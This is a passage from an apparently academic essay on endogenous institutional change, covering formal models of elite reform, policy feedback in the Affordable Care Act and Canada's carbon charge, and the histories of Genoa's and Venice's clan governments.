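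The Senate has a clause close to the one the elite would want. Since 1959 its standing rules have provided that they continue from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them as they prescribe. Under those rules, ending debate on a rule change takes two thirds of the senators voting. In 1975 a group of senators who wanted to make it easier to end debate tried to get round that requirement with a simple majority. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected that their motion broke the rules. He was probably right, but the Senate set his objection aside by majority vote, and the Vice President, who was presiding, said he would treat this as permission to go ahead. A compromise eventually lowered the threshold for ordinary bills to three fifths of all senators and kept two thirds for rule changes.

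Such clauses may still have value. Reformers had tried to change the Senate's debate rules at the start of nearly every Congress since 1949, and they mostly failed. Shepsle suggests that many senators expected to need the right to obstruct one day, on matters they cared about more. If so, the clause lasted because enough senators wanted to keep it, partly out of fear of what a majority might do later. He adds that legislators would often rather break a rule for one bill than revise it, since a revision affects every later bill.

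A breach may still set a precedent. In 2013 a Democratic Senate majority used a procedural ruling to end the need for sixty votes to close debate on most nominations, but exempted the Supreme Court. In 2017 a Republican majority used the same method to remove the exemption, so there was some basis for opposing the first change out of fear of the second.

Guarantees do not have to be perfect, either. Suppose that after the reform the elite keeps command of the army, so that in each period the middle class manages to bring in democracy only with probability p. Let V be the value to the elite of a constitutional monarchy. Then

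V = 6 + δ[(1 − p)V + p/(1 − δ)],

because next period the regime either survives or gives way to democracy, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). Solving for V and comparing it with 4/(1 − δ) shows that the elite reforms if

**p < 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).**

When p is 1, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.4. For an elite with δ = 0.9, p has to be below about 0.07, so the constitutional monarchy must be expected to last at least thirteen or fourteen periods. An elite with δ = 0.5 will accept a p as high as 0.67, which means the guarantee is more likely than not to fail in any given period. A more patient elite therefore needs a better guarantee, and a written clause may do little to lower p.

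### Reformers who misjudge what will follow

The discussion so far has assumed that the elite knows exactly where reform will lead, but reformers can misjudge this. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in 1985, set out to revive the Soviet system and expected the party to stay in charge. He loosened censorship and in 1989 held elections in which many seats were contested. Several senior party officials lost. In 1990 the new legislature removed the party's guaranteed leading role from the constitution. Party hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 to reverse course, but it failed. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, then suspended the party in Russia and later banned it. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

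As in the three-regime example, each of these steps gave power to people who wanted to go further, but here the party leadership took the first step anyway. A fairly ordinary mistake about p would have been enough to make it do so. If the leadership had a discount factor of 0.9 and believed that p was 0.05, it would have valued reform at about 44, against 40 for leaving things alone. If p was really 0.5, reform was worth only about 19.

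The Soviet case is less tidy than this suggests. The economy had been stagnating for years, and the price of oil, a major export, fell steeply in 1986. Leaving things alone may have been worth much less than 40, so a leader who foresaw everything might still have reformed. Gorbachev also may not have wanted what the party elite wanted. He was unwilling to use force on the scale that might have kept the party in power, and by some accounts he came to see democracy as a goal in itself. If so, he misjudged less than his colleagues did. The history fits the idea that reformers can lose control of the reforms they start, but we cannot tell from it how much of this was misjudgement.

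The Chinese Communist Party has had its officials study the Soviet collapse as a warning, which is some evidence that ruling groups think about reform as they do in the model.

### Stasis and path-dependent change

In the three-regime example, the elite stays in power, the regime stays the same, and everyone is poorer than they need be. In their later essay, Acemoglu and colleagues call this extreme form of persistence institutional stasis. They think economists and political scientists have given it too much attention, since most institutions are "in a constant state of flux". In what they call path-dependent change, institutions keep changing but the past can still matter a great deal, because earlier choices influence the direction of later change and how a society responds to a shock.

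The three regimes can illustrate this if the elite's payoff from absolute monarchy is *a* instead of 4. The elite then reforms if *a* is below 6 − 5δ, which is 2 when δ is 0.8. Suppose *a* is 4 in one country, where earlier rulers built an efficient tax office, and 2.5 in its neighbour. A fall in trade then lowers *a* by 1 in both countries. The first elite keeps the monarchy because *a* is still 3, but the second reforms because *a* is now 1.5, and democracy follows. The trade shock set off the change, but the difference in tax offices is needed to explain why only one monarchy fell.

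Claims of persistence are harder to test when change is path-dependent. Historians can test for stasis by checking whether a country has the same institutions as a century ago. But after path-dependent change, its institutions may look completely different and still be shaped by the old ones, so historians have to compare countries that began with different institutions and then met similar shocks. The idea of path dependence may also become too flexible, since with enough ingenuity almost any sequence of events will look path-dependent afterwards.

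More recent formal work has looked at policies that change who makes the decisions. Gieczewski and Kosterina (2024), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, model an organisation that tries a risky policy and whose members can leave. Bad results make everyone more doubtful, which should end the experiment, but the most doubtful members leave and the enthusiasts remain to vote. The organisation may therefore continue the policy for ever, even as bad results accumulate. This shift in power keeps a failing policy in place even though the members look ahead, whereas a similar shift in the three-regime example makes an attractive reform unstable. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey related problems in dictatorships, including why a dictator may fill a job that requires competence with someone who is merely loyal. An able minister would improve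 the government but might also be better placed to take it over.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Greif and Laitin assume that people do not foresee the long-run effects of their institutions, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that they do. These assumptions cannot both be true of the same people and the same effect. They also lead us to expect different historical evidence. If an institution eroded unnoticed, its end should have surprised the people living under it, and their letters and debates from the preceding decades should show little concern about the feature that was changing. If fear of later changes held an institution in place, the powerful should have known of improvements and rejected them, and someone at the time should have explained why.

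Public warnings about where a reform will lead may not show what its opponents believe. Opponents have reason to predict ruin whether or not they expect it, and an elite that wants to keep its privileges will find it more respectable to warn of a slippery slope than to defend those privileges. Private statements are better evidence than speeches in parliament. Silence is also ambiguous because, as Greif and Laitin point out, someone who notices that an institution is eroding may gain by keeping quiet.

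The accounts also tend to suit different situations. Thousands of traders who follow a custom have little reason to work out how it will affect the next century, and none of them could change it alone. A king or a ruling party can change the rules, has a lot to lose, and can pay advisers to think about the consequences. Such rulers probably have more foresight than the traders, although the Soviet case suggests that it may still not be enough.

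Both accounts can be true of one institution if they concern different features of it. The 2012 model takes the payoffs and winning coalitions in each state as fixed, but slow erosion might alter them. Suppose the elite's payoff from absolute monarchy starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 each period, perhaps because the regime drives away its most productive subjects. With δ = 0.8, the elite prefers to keep the monarchy as long as this payoff is at least 2. It reforms in the 22nd period, when the payoff has dropped to 1.9, knowing that democracy will follow. The elite kept the monarchy long after a better regime was available because it foresaw this outcome, and erosion determined when it finally reformed.

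In this case it makes no difference whether the elite sees the decline coming. An elite that expects the payoff to stay at its present level compares that payoff (4, then 3.9, and so on) with the value of reform, and reforms when the payoff falls below 2. An elite that foresees the whole decline compares reforming now with waiting one more period, and reforms at the same point. The elite decides alone, whereas each of Greif and Laitin's merchants was honest only because of what he expected the other to do later, so knowledge of the decline ended their cooperation at once. Foresight undermines cooperation when people rely on one another's future conduct, so a historian who finds that everyone saw a decline coming still has to ask whose cooperation the institution needed.

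## Policies that win or lose their own supporters

Policy feedback, the third account of change from within, concerns how a government programme changes the people who decide its future. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, turned scattered observations about it into a general argument. Policies give people money and reasons to organise, and lead them to make long-term plans that a later change of policy would upset. Policy feedback can occur whether or not those people foresee where this will lead.

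### How programmes build a constituency

Theda Skocpol described an early example of a policy that won its own supporters in a 1992 book on American social policy. After the Civil War, the federal government paid pensions to Union veterans. As Congress made the pensions more generous, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, their main organisation, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions.

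In a 1994 book, Pierson looked at two leaders who wanted to shrink the welfare state, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. In May 1981 Reagan's administration proposed a deep cut in Social Security, the federal pension, for people who retired early. The Senate voted 96–0 against any such sudden and unfair cut. Thatcher had more success. In 1986 her government heavily cut Britain's earnings-related state pension, which few people were drawing much from because it had begun only in 1978.

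The comparison suggests that older programmes are safer, but a British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons also faces far fewer obstacles than an American president. Thatcher's government also reduced the basic state pension, which nearly every pensioner received, by deciding in 1980 to raise it in line with prices instead of wages. Pensioners lost a little more each year rather than facing one large cut, so the number of people who benefit from a programme may matter less if they do not notice what they are losing.

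Pierson later used an idea from economics, increasing returns, to explain why old programmes last. The longer people follow one course, the more it benefits them compared with the alternatives. They have put money and effort into setting it up, learned how to use it, fitted their plans to other people's and come to expect it to continue. In most public pension schemes, for instance, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government wanted workers to save for their own old age instead, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and its own. The extra payment is small when the scheme is new but enormous forty years later, whether or not pensioners have a lobby.

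### Support can grow while benefits shrink

Greif and Laitin shared Pierson's aims but thought he conflated a programme's benefits with its stability. In their example, a public pension helps to make the population older, which lowers the pension's return but increases its political support.

As a population ages, a pension scheme can become less generous but harder to abolish. Suppose a country has 100 adults, 75 of them workers and 25 pensioners, and each worker pays a tenth of the average wage into the scheme. The contributions fund a pension of 7.5/25, or 30% of the average wage. If the population ages until there are 60 workers and 40 pensioners, the same contribution rate funds a pension of only 6/40, or 15%. But if everyone votes and all the pensioners want to keep the scheme, the number of workers they need for a majority falls from 26 of 75 to 11 of 60.

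Greif and Laitin add the condition "other things equal", which matters here because keeping the pension at 30% of the wage would require the workers to pay twice as much, giving them a stronger reason to object. Governments sometimes avoid this conflict by worsening the terms for people who are not yet paying attention. Social Security survived a shortage of money in 1983 after Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but only for people born in 1938 or later, the oldest of whom were then about 45.

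Greif and Laitin also objected that, in Pierson's account, programmes strengthen themselves but are weakened from outside. In their view, every institution both strengthens and weakens itself at the same time. The Civil War pensions are a good example. Politicians used them to reward party supporters, and by Skocpol's account the resulting reputation for patronage weakened support for the pensions and for a general old-age pension.

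### Three ways to lose support

Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that feedback which weakens a policy was likely to be common, although most research had concentrated on feedback which strengthens it. In 2015 they described three mechanisms by which a policy could become self-undermining, a term they took from Greif and Laitin.

A policy can undermine itself by imposing losses that organised groups did not expect. A group may have accepted a bargain whose benefits came early and whose costs came late, or legislators may have made hurried compromises without working out their effects. The risk to the policy is greatest when the costs appear soon, before the losers have adapted to it, and when the losers are well organised and the winners are not. Grace Skogstad found something similar in the European Union's support for biofuels. Farmers, manufacturers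 and environmental groups all backed it at first, but part of this coalition turned against it once the effects on land use and food prices became clearer. The EU then reduced its support without ending it.

A policy's opponents can also weaken its support by emphasizing what voters lose from it. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. If a loss weighs twice as much as a gain, a policy that takes $80 from a household and gives it $100 leaves it $20 better off but feels like 100 − 2 × 80, or −60. Jacobs and Weaver expect this strategy to work best when prominent politicians can win votes by presenting a policy as a source of losses.

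*Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015) describes an extreme case. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and made its better-off members pay for the new benefits. The charges were high, visible and immediate, while many of the benefits came later. The financing confused even people who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law the following year.

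The remaining mechanism is a change in which alternatives people take seriously. These usually become fewer as a policy ages, until politicians discuss only small repairs. But if the repairs keep failing, and experts outside the government's usual circle are working on the problem, the number of alternatives can grow again. In 2006 Massachusetts found a way to cover most of its uninsured residents without taking away anyone else's insurance. This gave a model to Democrats in Congress, who remembered how President Clinton's more disruptive plan had failed in 1994.

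None of these mechanisms is usually enough to end a policy. Oberlander and Weaver point out that the losers may have to wait for sympathetic politicians to win office, and that in a country where many bodies can block a law, a policy may continue after losing its support. This is close to Muthoo and Shepsle's condition that a coalition must both want and be able to replace the rules.

### The Affordable Care Act

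Democrats modelled the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, on the Massachusetts law, and Congress passed it in March 2010 without any Republican votes. It subsidised private insurance, expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. Its designers knew about feedback, so they let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26 starting in 2010, but scheduled a 40% tax on expensive insurance plans for 2018. Democrats expected the law to become popular once people began to benefit from it, as Medicare had.

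In March 2015, five years after the Affordable Care Act passed, polls showed 47% of Americans opposed to the law and 40% in favour, even though the number of uninsured people had fallen by 9 to 12 million in the first year of its main provisions. Oberlander and Weaver traced part of the law's unpopularity to losses that its supporters had overlooked. In the autumn of 2013, insurers cancelled many policies that people had bought for themselves, although President Obama had promised that anyone who liked their plan could keep it. Only about 5% of Americans bought insurance this way, so legislators had paid them little attention. Republicans combined real complaints like this one with invented ones, such as the claim that "death panels" would ration care for the old.

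If these effects had been as strong as they looked in 2015, the law should have been repealed in 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. They came close in July, when a repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. But Republicans had never agreed on a replacement that would not take insurance away from some twenty million people, so they had far fewer alternatives than seven years of promises to "repeal and replace" had suggested.

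Public approval of the law also rose after the repeal effort, and since then more people have viewed it favourably than unfavourably, according to polls in *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Loss aversion probably helped, since by 2017 it was the law's supporters who could talk about people losing their insurance. The timing fits this explanation, though a national trend cannot show why individuals changed their minds.

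Congress removed several provisions that had weakened support for the Affordable Care Act, and the rest of the law survived. It cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero from 2019, and that same year it repealed the tax on expensive health plans before anyone had paid it. Oberlander and Weaver had predicted in 2015 that the tax would mostly undermine itself, but that the penalty might endanger the whole reform.

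Even so, opinion of the law still depends heavily on party. In March 2026, 61% of Americans viewed it favourably, including 90% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans (KFF, *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently*, 2026). In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Lawrence Jacobs (not Alan Jacobs, Weaver's co-author) and Mettler interviewed the same people repeatedly as the law took effect, and found that partisanship and distrust of government could offset the influence of its benefits. Galvin and Thurston's *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* (2017) adds that people who come to like a policy may still not vote for the party behind it. It cites a finding that Republicans who gained insurance through the law were more likely to support it, but not necessarily to support the Democrats.

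Popularity did not protect every part of the Affordable Care Act. The increase in insurance subsidies that Congress passed in 2021 was due to lapse at the end of 2025. KFF (2025) found in September that 78% of adults, including 59% of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend it. The dispute led to the longest government shutdown in American history, during which KFF (2025) found that Republican support for an extension had dropped to half. Congress let the increase lapse. The law's opponents only had to block a bill, whereas in 2017 they had needed to pass one. ThinkAdvisor's *Americans Are More Worried About Health Care Costs Than Gas or Groceries* (2026) gave an estimate that 7.3 million people would lose their coverage under the law in 2026.

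### Canada's carbon charge

Canada's federal government tried to win supporters for its carbon charge by returning about 90% of the proceeds to households, in payments that did not depend on how much fuel they used. From April 2019, people paid the charge on petrol and other fuels in provinces without a sufficient carbon price of their own. The charge began at C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached C$80 in April 2024, when it added nearly 18 cents to the price of a litre of petrol. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 that year.

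The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses public finances for Canada's parliament, found that most households got back more than they paid in the charge. The office also published estimates that counted wider effects on jobs and investment, in which many households lost. In 2024, after opponents had been quoting these estimates for some time, the office admitted that they had wrongly included the effects of a separate charge on industry.

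On 14 March 2025, his first day as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney ordered that the consumer carbon charge drop to zero from 1 April. His own Liberal Party had introduced the charge, and he kept the version that applied to industry. The last rebates went out later in April. The Liberals won the election on 28 April.

The politics of the charge resembled the $80 and $100 example. Drivers saw the cost whenever they bought petrol, but received the rebate less often. It came at first with the yearly tax return, and from 2022 as a quarterly bank deposit, often with an unclear label. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned under the slogan "axe the tax".

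Better publicity might not have solved the problem. In a study published in 2022, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the charge. Many people did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. But when the researchers told them the true amount, support for the charge did not rise, and it may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty explained people's views of the rebate better than their financial interests did. The surveys ended in 2020, when the charge was still low, so they don't show how people reacted to the later increases.

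It is harder to say whether the charge undermined itself. The Liberals won the elections of 2019 and 2021 with the charge in force, and in 2021 even the Conservatives proposed a consumer carbon price of their own. Then inflation rose to 8.1% in June 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to the charge, and voters became much more sensitive to the cost of fuel. This looks like an outside shock, but the government had also scheduled an increase in the charge every April. The charge therefore kept rising while people were struggling with other prices, and its opponents had another opportunity to attack it each spring. With a lower or flatter charge, the same inflation might have done less damage.

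In October 2023 the government tried to repair the policy by suspending the charge on heating oil for three years, but this made things worse. The suspension mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, where many homes burn oil and the Liberals held many seats. Saskatchewan, where most people heat with natural gas, demanded the same treatment. When it didn't get it, the province stopped collecting the charge on home heating in January 2024. After the exemption, the government's argument that everyone was better off with the charge and the rebate was no longer very convincing.

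Families lost their rebates when the charge ended, so one might have expected loss aversion to protect it, as it seems to have protected the Affordable Care Act. One likely reason it did not is that few people had come to rely on the rebates or even knew how large they were. Insurers and hospitals also earned a good deal of money from the American law, whereas no industry depended on Canadian household rebates. Repeal was also simple, because Carney could set the charge to zero without a vote in parliament and nobody had to design a replacement. Advocates who consider only who gains and loses money from a policy may therefore overestimate how safe it is.

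### The open internet

Feedback can also cross borders. In *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order* (2021), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the rules of the open internet helped turn democracies against those rules. The order they describe rests on the norms that information should move freely between countries and that private companies, rather than governments, should manage what people post. The United States promoted both norms from the 1990s, for example through a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users write. Western governments expected openness to spread liberal politics abroad.

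Authoritarian governments saw the same possibility as a threat. They tightened control at home, and some of them began to exploit the openness of other countries. Before the 2016 American election, workers at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook later told Congress that their posts might have reached 126 million people. Politicians in democracies who had been content to let platforms govern themselves now had a reason to reconsider. In Farrell and Newman's account, openness weakened the domestic bargains it depended on.

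This resembles Jacobs and Weaver's unexpected losses, except that foreign governments caused the losses deliberately. Russia's hostility came from outside the order, but Russia would have found it much harder to reach American voters without open platforms, so the change was at least partly endogenous.

The argument is less convincing about how much of the change it explains. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied American Twitter users and found that 1% of them accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, with no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Governments may still have acted because they believed the campaign had worked, but feedback from perceived harm differs from feedback from actual harm, and it depends more on how politicians and journalists reported the events. Democracies also had other complaints about the platforms. Germany's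 2017 law, which required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours, was mainly a response to hate speech.

### How often researchers trace the whole loop

Policy feedback theory holds that a policy changes politics, and the new politics then changes the policy. Hong and Mei reviewed 183 journal articles on the subject and found that more than half did not address this loop. They conclude that research on self-reinforcing and self-undermining effects is still at an early stage.

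Much of the best evidence shows that a policy can affect politics, but not that those political effects go on to change the policy. Several studies compared American states that expanded Medicaid with states that did not, and found that expansion increased voter turnout among the people it was meant to help. To show that this higher turnout protected Medicaid, researchers would also have to find that the extra voters changed what legislators later did about the program. That may take decades, and other changes over that time will make the effect harder to isolate.

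It is hard to show that a policy lasted because it strengthened its supporters, since whatever produced the policy may also preserve it. If a powerful farm lobby wins a subsidy and is still able to defend it twenty years later, the subsidy may have strengthened the lobby, or the lobby may have been strong enough all along. To tell the difference, a historian would need to know how the lobby's membership, money and influence changed after the subsidy began, and preferably how similar lobbies that failed to win one fared.

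## Erosion or outside shock in Genoa, Venice and later cases

Historians can usually find an outside event shortly before an institution's collapse. Chroniclers recorded invasions and the deaths of kings, but few noticed a slow change in what the parties gained from keeping a bargain. The outside event is therefore the obvious explanation, and anyone who argues for erosion has to show that the event alone would not have been enough to cause the collapse.

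### The case for shocks

The political scientist Barry Weingast summed up the usual view in a 1996 essay that Greif and Laitin quote: "institutions are the endogenous variable, adjusting as exogenous circumstances change". This approach lets historians check the cause separately from the effect. For example, they can find out when an emperor crossed the Alps without knowing what happened in Genoa afterwards.

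Przeworski makes a more radical argument in *The Last Instance*. If the only institutions that can survive under given conditions are those that keep the powerful in power, then institutions have no influence of their own and only pass on the effects of those conditions. Przeworski imagines a basketball game with fair rules and an impartial referee, in which one team's players are seven feet tall and the other's are barely five, so height decides the game. The short team could ask for a lower basket, but if tall people also make the rules, they will refuse.

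On this argument, what looks like an institution undermining itself may be caused by the conditions that produced the institution. But Przeworski thinks that institutions and economic development cause each other, which makes rival theories hard to test.

### Genoa's clans and the emperor

Genoa is the main historical case for Greif and Laitin's theory, though its history is also full of outside events. The fullest account is *Building a State*, the Genoa chapter of Greif's 2006 book. Shortly after 1096, Genoa's residents formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the money and armed men to make it work. Together they could raid other ports or use their naval strength to obtain trading privileges, such as lower customs duties or a merchants' quarter, from rulers around the Mediterranean.

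No judge or army had power over the clans. Each expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each kept enough armed men to make an attack unprofitable. Trading privileges put this mutual deterrence at risk because they made the city more valuable to control. Joint raids helped preserve deterrence, since a clan that attacked the other would lose its partner in future raids.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. (In Greif's own model, the clans also choose how much to spend on arms.) Suppose privileges bring in T a year and joint raids bring in P, and the clans split both equally. A clan that attacks wins with probability q. The winner keeps all of T from then on, the loser gets nothing, the raids stop, and the war costs the attacker the equivalent of c a year. Peace is worth (T + P)/2 a year to each clan and attacking is worth qT − c, so a clan with better than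 even odds keeps the peace only if

**T ≤ (P/2 + c)/(q − 1/2).**

If P is 16, c is 2 and one clan has a temporary advantage that raises q to 0.6, peace survives as long as T is at most 100. In practice this limit would fall as privileges grew, because the Genoese did not raid places that had granted them privileges.

Clans that understood this had good reason to turn down profitable privileges, and Greif argues that they did so. Both clans served on the consulate between 1102 and 1105, but they did not serve together again until 1154. By then neighbouring Pisa had privileges from Spain to Byzantium, the eastern Roman empire, though its population was at most 60% of Genoa's. Genoa apparently had none in Byzantium, Egypt or North Africa. A single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and did not have to worry about strengthening a rival.

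In 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, crossed the Alps with a large army to regain control of northern Italy, and the Genoese hurriedly began building walls. Such a threat makes a city less worth seizing, because the winner of a civil war would have to defend a weakened city against the emperor. If the winner could expect to keep only three quarters of the income, attacking would be worth 0.45T − 2, which is less than the value of peace at every level of T. Members of both clans now served as consuls, and by 1162 Genoa had gained privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. Long-distance trade recorded in the only Genoese notary's register that survives from those years peaked at fourteen times its 1155 level.

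In 1164 the Genoese had a fleet ready to help Barbarossa conquer Sicily, but he never came. According to Greif, he was busy with a civil war in Germany and a hostile league of Italian cities. The threat to Genoa receded, and the clans went to war that year. If T was 80 before the emperor's arrival, peace was worth 48 to the stronger clan and attacking 46. If T had since risen to 200, peace was worth 108 and attacking 118.

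The clans could not easily avoid fighting by bargaining. A clan ready to attack would want a larger share of the income, but it could use that share to hire more soldiers, so its rival might prefer to fight at once. They fought from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194. A chronicler blamed "the mutual envy of the many men who greatly wished to hold office".

Greif and Laitin argue for erosion by comparing the years before 1154 with the years after 1164. The emperor posed little threat in either period, but Genoa was at peace in the first and at war in the second, so something inside the city must have changed in between. The quasi-parameters they name are the city's wealth, the clans' military strength and networks of followers, and people's identification with their clan.

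This is a good argument against the view that only present outside conditions matter, but weaker evidence that the institution undermined itself. Privileges grew quickly after 1154 because of the emperor. Before that, on Greif's own account, the clans had limited them to preserve the peace. A temporary threat can change a city and leave it more fragile even if its institutions would otherwise have been stable.

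The arms race is better evidence of change from within. The clans were already building fortified enclaves by 1143, eleven years before Barbarossa came, because each needed to deter the others. But Genoa before 1154 is a poor example of unnoticed erosion, because the clans seem to have understood well what more privileges would do. In this they resemble the elite that refuses a constitutional monarchy.

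### The podestà

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, wanted Genoa's navy for his own attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute and threatened to set up a rival commune. Henry's agent proposed that Genoa accept a podestà, an outsider who would govern the city. Both clans agreed and joined the campaign. When the podestà died during it, the Genoese appointed another without asking Henry and kept the office after he objected.

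The podestà usually served for one year as military leader, judge and administrator, and brought his own soldiers. In Greif's model, he must be strong enough to tip the balance in favour of a clan under attack, but too weak to take the city for himself. His weakness also discourages him from helping one clan take control. Once in power, that clan would never pay him more than it would cost to fight him, which is little because he is weak, so he does better to collect the generous wage the city has promised him.

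The Genoese also barred the podestà and his close relatives from marrying, buying property or doing business in Genoa, so that he remained an outsider. At the end of his term he had to wait fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then stay away for several years. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% a year between 1160 and 1191.

The system relied on a balance between armed clans, so the clans kept arming. Weaker families joined stronger ones in *alberghi*, groups that took a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. The clans also recruited followers among the *popolo*, the residents outside the nobility. Many of the popolo grew rich from overseas trade, which was open to everyone, and they eventually formed their own faction. In 1339, a mutiny by unpaid sailors set off a wider revolt.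 A crowd acclaimed Simone Boccanegra as Genoa's first doge, and the new regime barred nobles from that office.

Erosion explains 1339 better than it explains 1164, since an unpaid crew is a small shock and the popolo had been gaining strength for generations. But the date is less clear than it looks, because for long periods before 1339, captains from powerful families or foreign lords had more power in Genoa than the podestà. The podestà system also formally lasted 145 years. Every regime ends eventually, so its end alone is not evidence that it undermined itself.

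### Venice and its shared gains

Venice began in much the same way, with its clans fighting for centuries over the office of Doge, the head of state. According to Greif and Laitin, the clans then built an arrangement in which each expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over the city.

The rules supported this expectation by leaving the clans little to fight over. New councils limited the Doge's power from 1032, and from 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice. The Great Council, which included all the main clans, began the selection of a new Doge by drawing a committee of thirty by lot. Nine more rounds of lots and nominations followed before a candidate went to the city's assembly for approval. No committee could include two members of the same family. Most other offices had short terms so that many clans had a turn, and every important clan received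 a share of the profits from Venice's overseas possessions.

| Quasi-parameter | Effect in Genoa | Effect in Venice |
|---|---|---|
| **Wealth from trade** | Made the city a richer prize | Gave every clan more to lose from disorder |
| **Strength of the clans** | Grew, because each clan feared the other | Declined, because arming brought little benefit |
| **Loyalties** | To the clan, with a duty of revenge | Increasingly to the city |
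| **The popolo** | Became a faction that could upset the balance | Formed no faction, because clans had little reason to recruit followers |

Growing wealth weakened the regime in Genoa, where the winner of a civil war could take everything, and strengthened it in Venice, where every clan already had a share and would fight to keep it. A list of quasi-parameters is therefore of very little use for prediction without the rules for dividing the gains.

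### How trade opened and then closed Venetian politics

Venice looks less like a success story in Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014). They argue that long-distance trade first opened the city's politics and later closed them.

In their account, trade grew after Byzantium recaptured the sea lanes of the eastern Mediterranean in the 960s, and many new families became rich. The number of people endorsing the Doge's official documents, a mark of social standing, rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, and most came from families absent from earlier Venetian documents. In 1032 these merchants ended the practice by which Doges passed the office to relatives. In 1082 Byzantium gave Venetians duty-free access to 23 ports in return for naval help, and trade grew faster. In 1172, after a disastrous expedition against Byzantium, a mob killed the Doge, and the leading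 merchant families set up the Great Council.

Greif and Laitin also begin with an outside change, the decline of Byzantine naval power, which they think made cooperation more valuable. Puga and Trefler start instead from the earlier recovery of that power. The recovery fits the limits on the Doge in 1032 better, since Greif and Laitin date the decline to the end of the eleventh century.

Trade also made a few families extremely rich, and they used their wealth to shut others out. Puga and Trefler compiled the names of 8,178 elected members of the Great Council from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none at the end, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even some of the oldest families were losing ground. After four failed attempts to restrict entry, the Great Council passed a motion in February 1297 that gave a small group of powerful families control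 over who could join. By 1323 membership was hereditary. The annual rate at which families dropped out fell from 1.2% to 0.14%.

The same families then restricted trade. Poorer merchants had been able to take part through the *colleganza*, a contract in which an investor supplied the goods and usually took three quarters of the profit, while a travelling merchant did the work and took the rest. Puga and Trefler found 381 of these contracts in 2,833 commercial documents and checked whether the people named in them came from families that sat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

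| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

In 1324 a new law forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept poorer merchants out of large-scale trade. Some of the decline in the share of contracts involving commoners might reflect which notaries' papers survive. But the share also fell among the contracts of one notary who worked both before and after the law, from 7 of 44 to 1 of 34. With so few contracts, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in sixteen. The fall from about half in the mid-thirteenth century is much harder to dismiss as chance.

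The closure lasted. Puga and Trefler also traced 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599. The twelve families most active in the valuable galley trade around 1500 were all among the best connected by marriage. Nearly all of the best-connected families in the fifteenth century had held many council seats before 1297.

None of this directly contradicts Greif and Laitin. Puga and Trefler say little about rivalry between clans because others have studied it, and they present their work as a complement to Greif's. But their account suggests that "self-reinforcing" is too broad a description of Venice. The limits on the Doge lasted, while open entry to politics and trade produced an elite that abolished open entry. The elite also needed force to do this. The years from 1300 to 1355 were the most violent in the city since 976, and after a failed revolt in 1310 the Great Council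 created the Council of Ten, which grew into a secret police. The leading families had also brought 107 other families into the Great Council by 1323, many of which might otherwise have joined the opposition. Supporters of the closure proposed the same restriction five times in eleven years, so it was deliberate and hardly unnoticed. Trade came largely from outside, but whom it enriched, and what they could do with their wealth, depended on Venetian rules.

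### Elster's criticism

Greif's work on Genoa also appeared in *Analytic Narratives* (1998), which he wrote with Weingast and three others. Mongin (2018) explains that an analytic narrative is a historical account that draws its analysis from theories of rational decision-making, especially game theory. In *Rational Choice History*, the philosopher Elster (2000) called the book "a case of excessive ambition". He objected that it treated large groups as single people with one set of aims, had too little direct evidence of what people intended and believed, and neglected motives other than rational calculation.

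Each of these objections applies to some extent in Genoa. Greif treats each clan as one actor for simplicity, but he also cites an oath of 1144 in which Ugo Embriaco promised to commit no hostile acts against Willielmus Embriaco, a member of his own family. The chronicler attributed the civil war to envy. A clan that fights for revenge may attack even when its expected gain is negative, and no calculation of T and P would reveal this.

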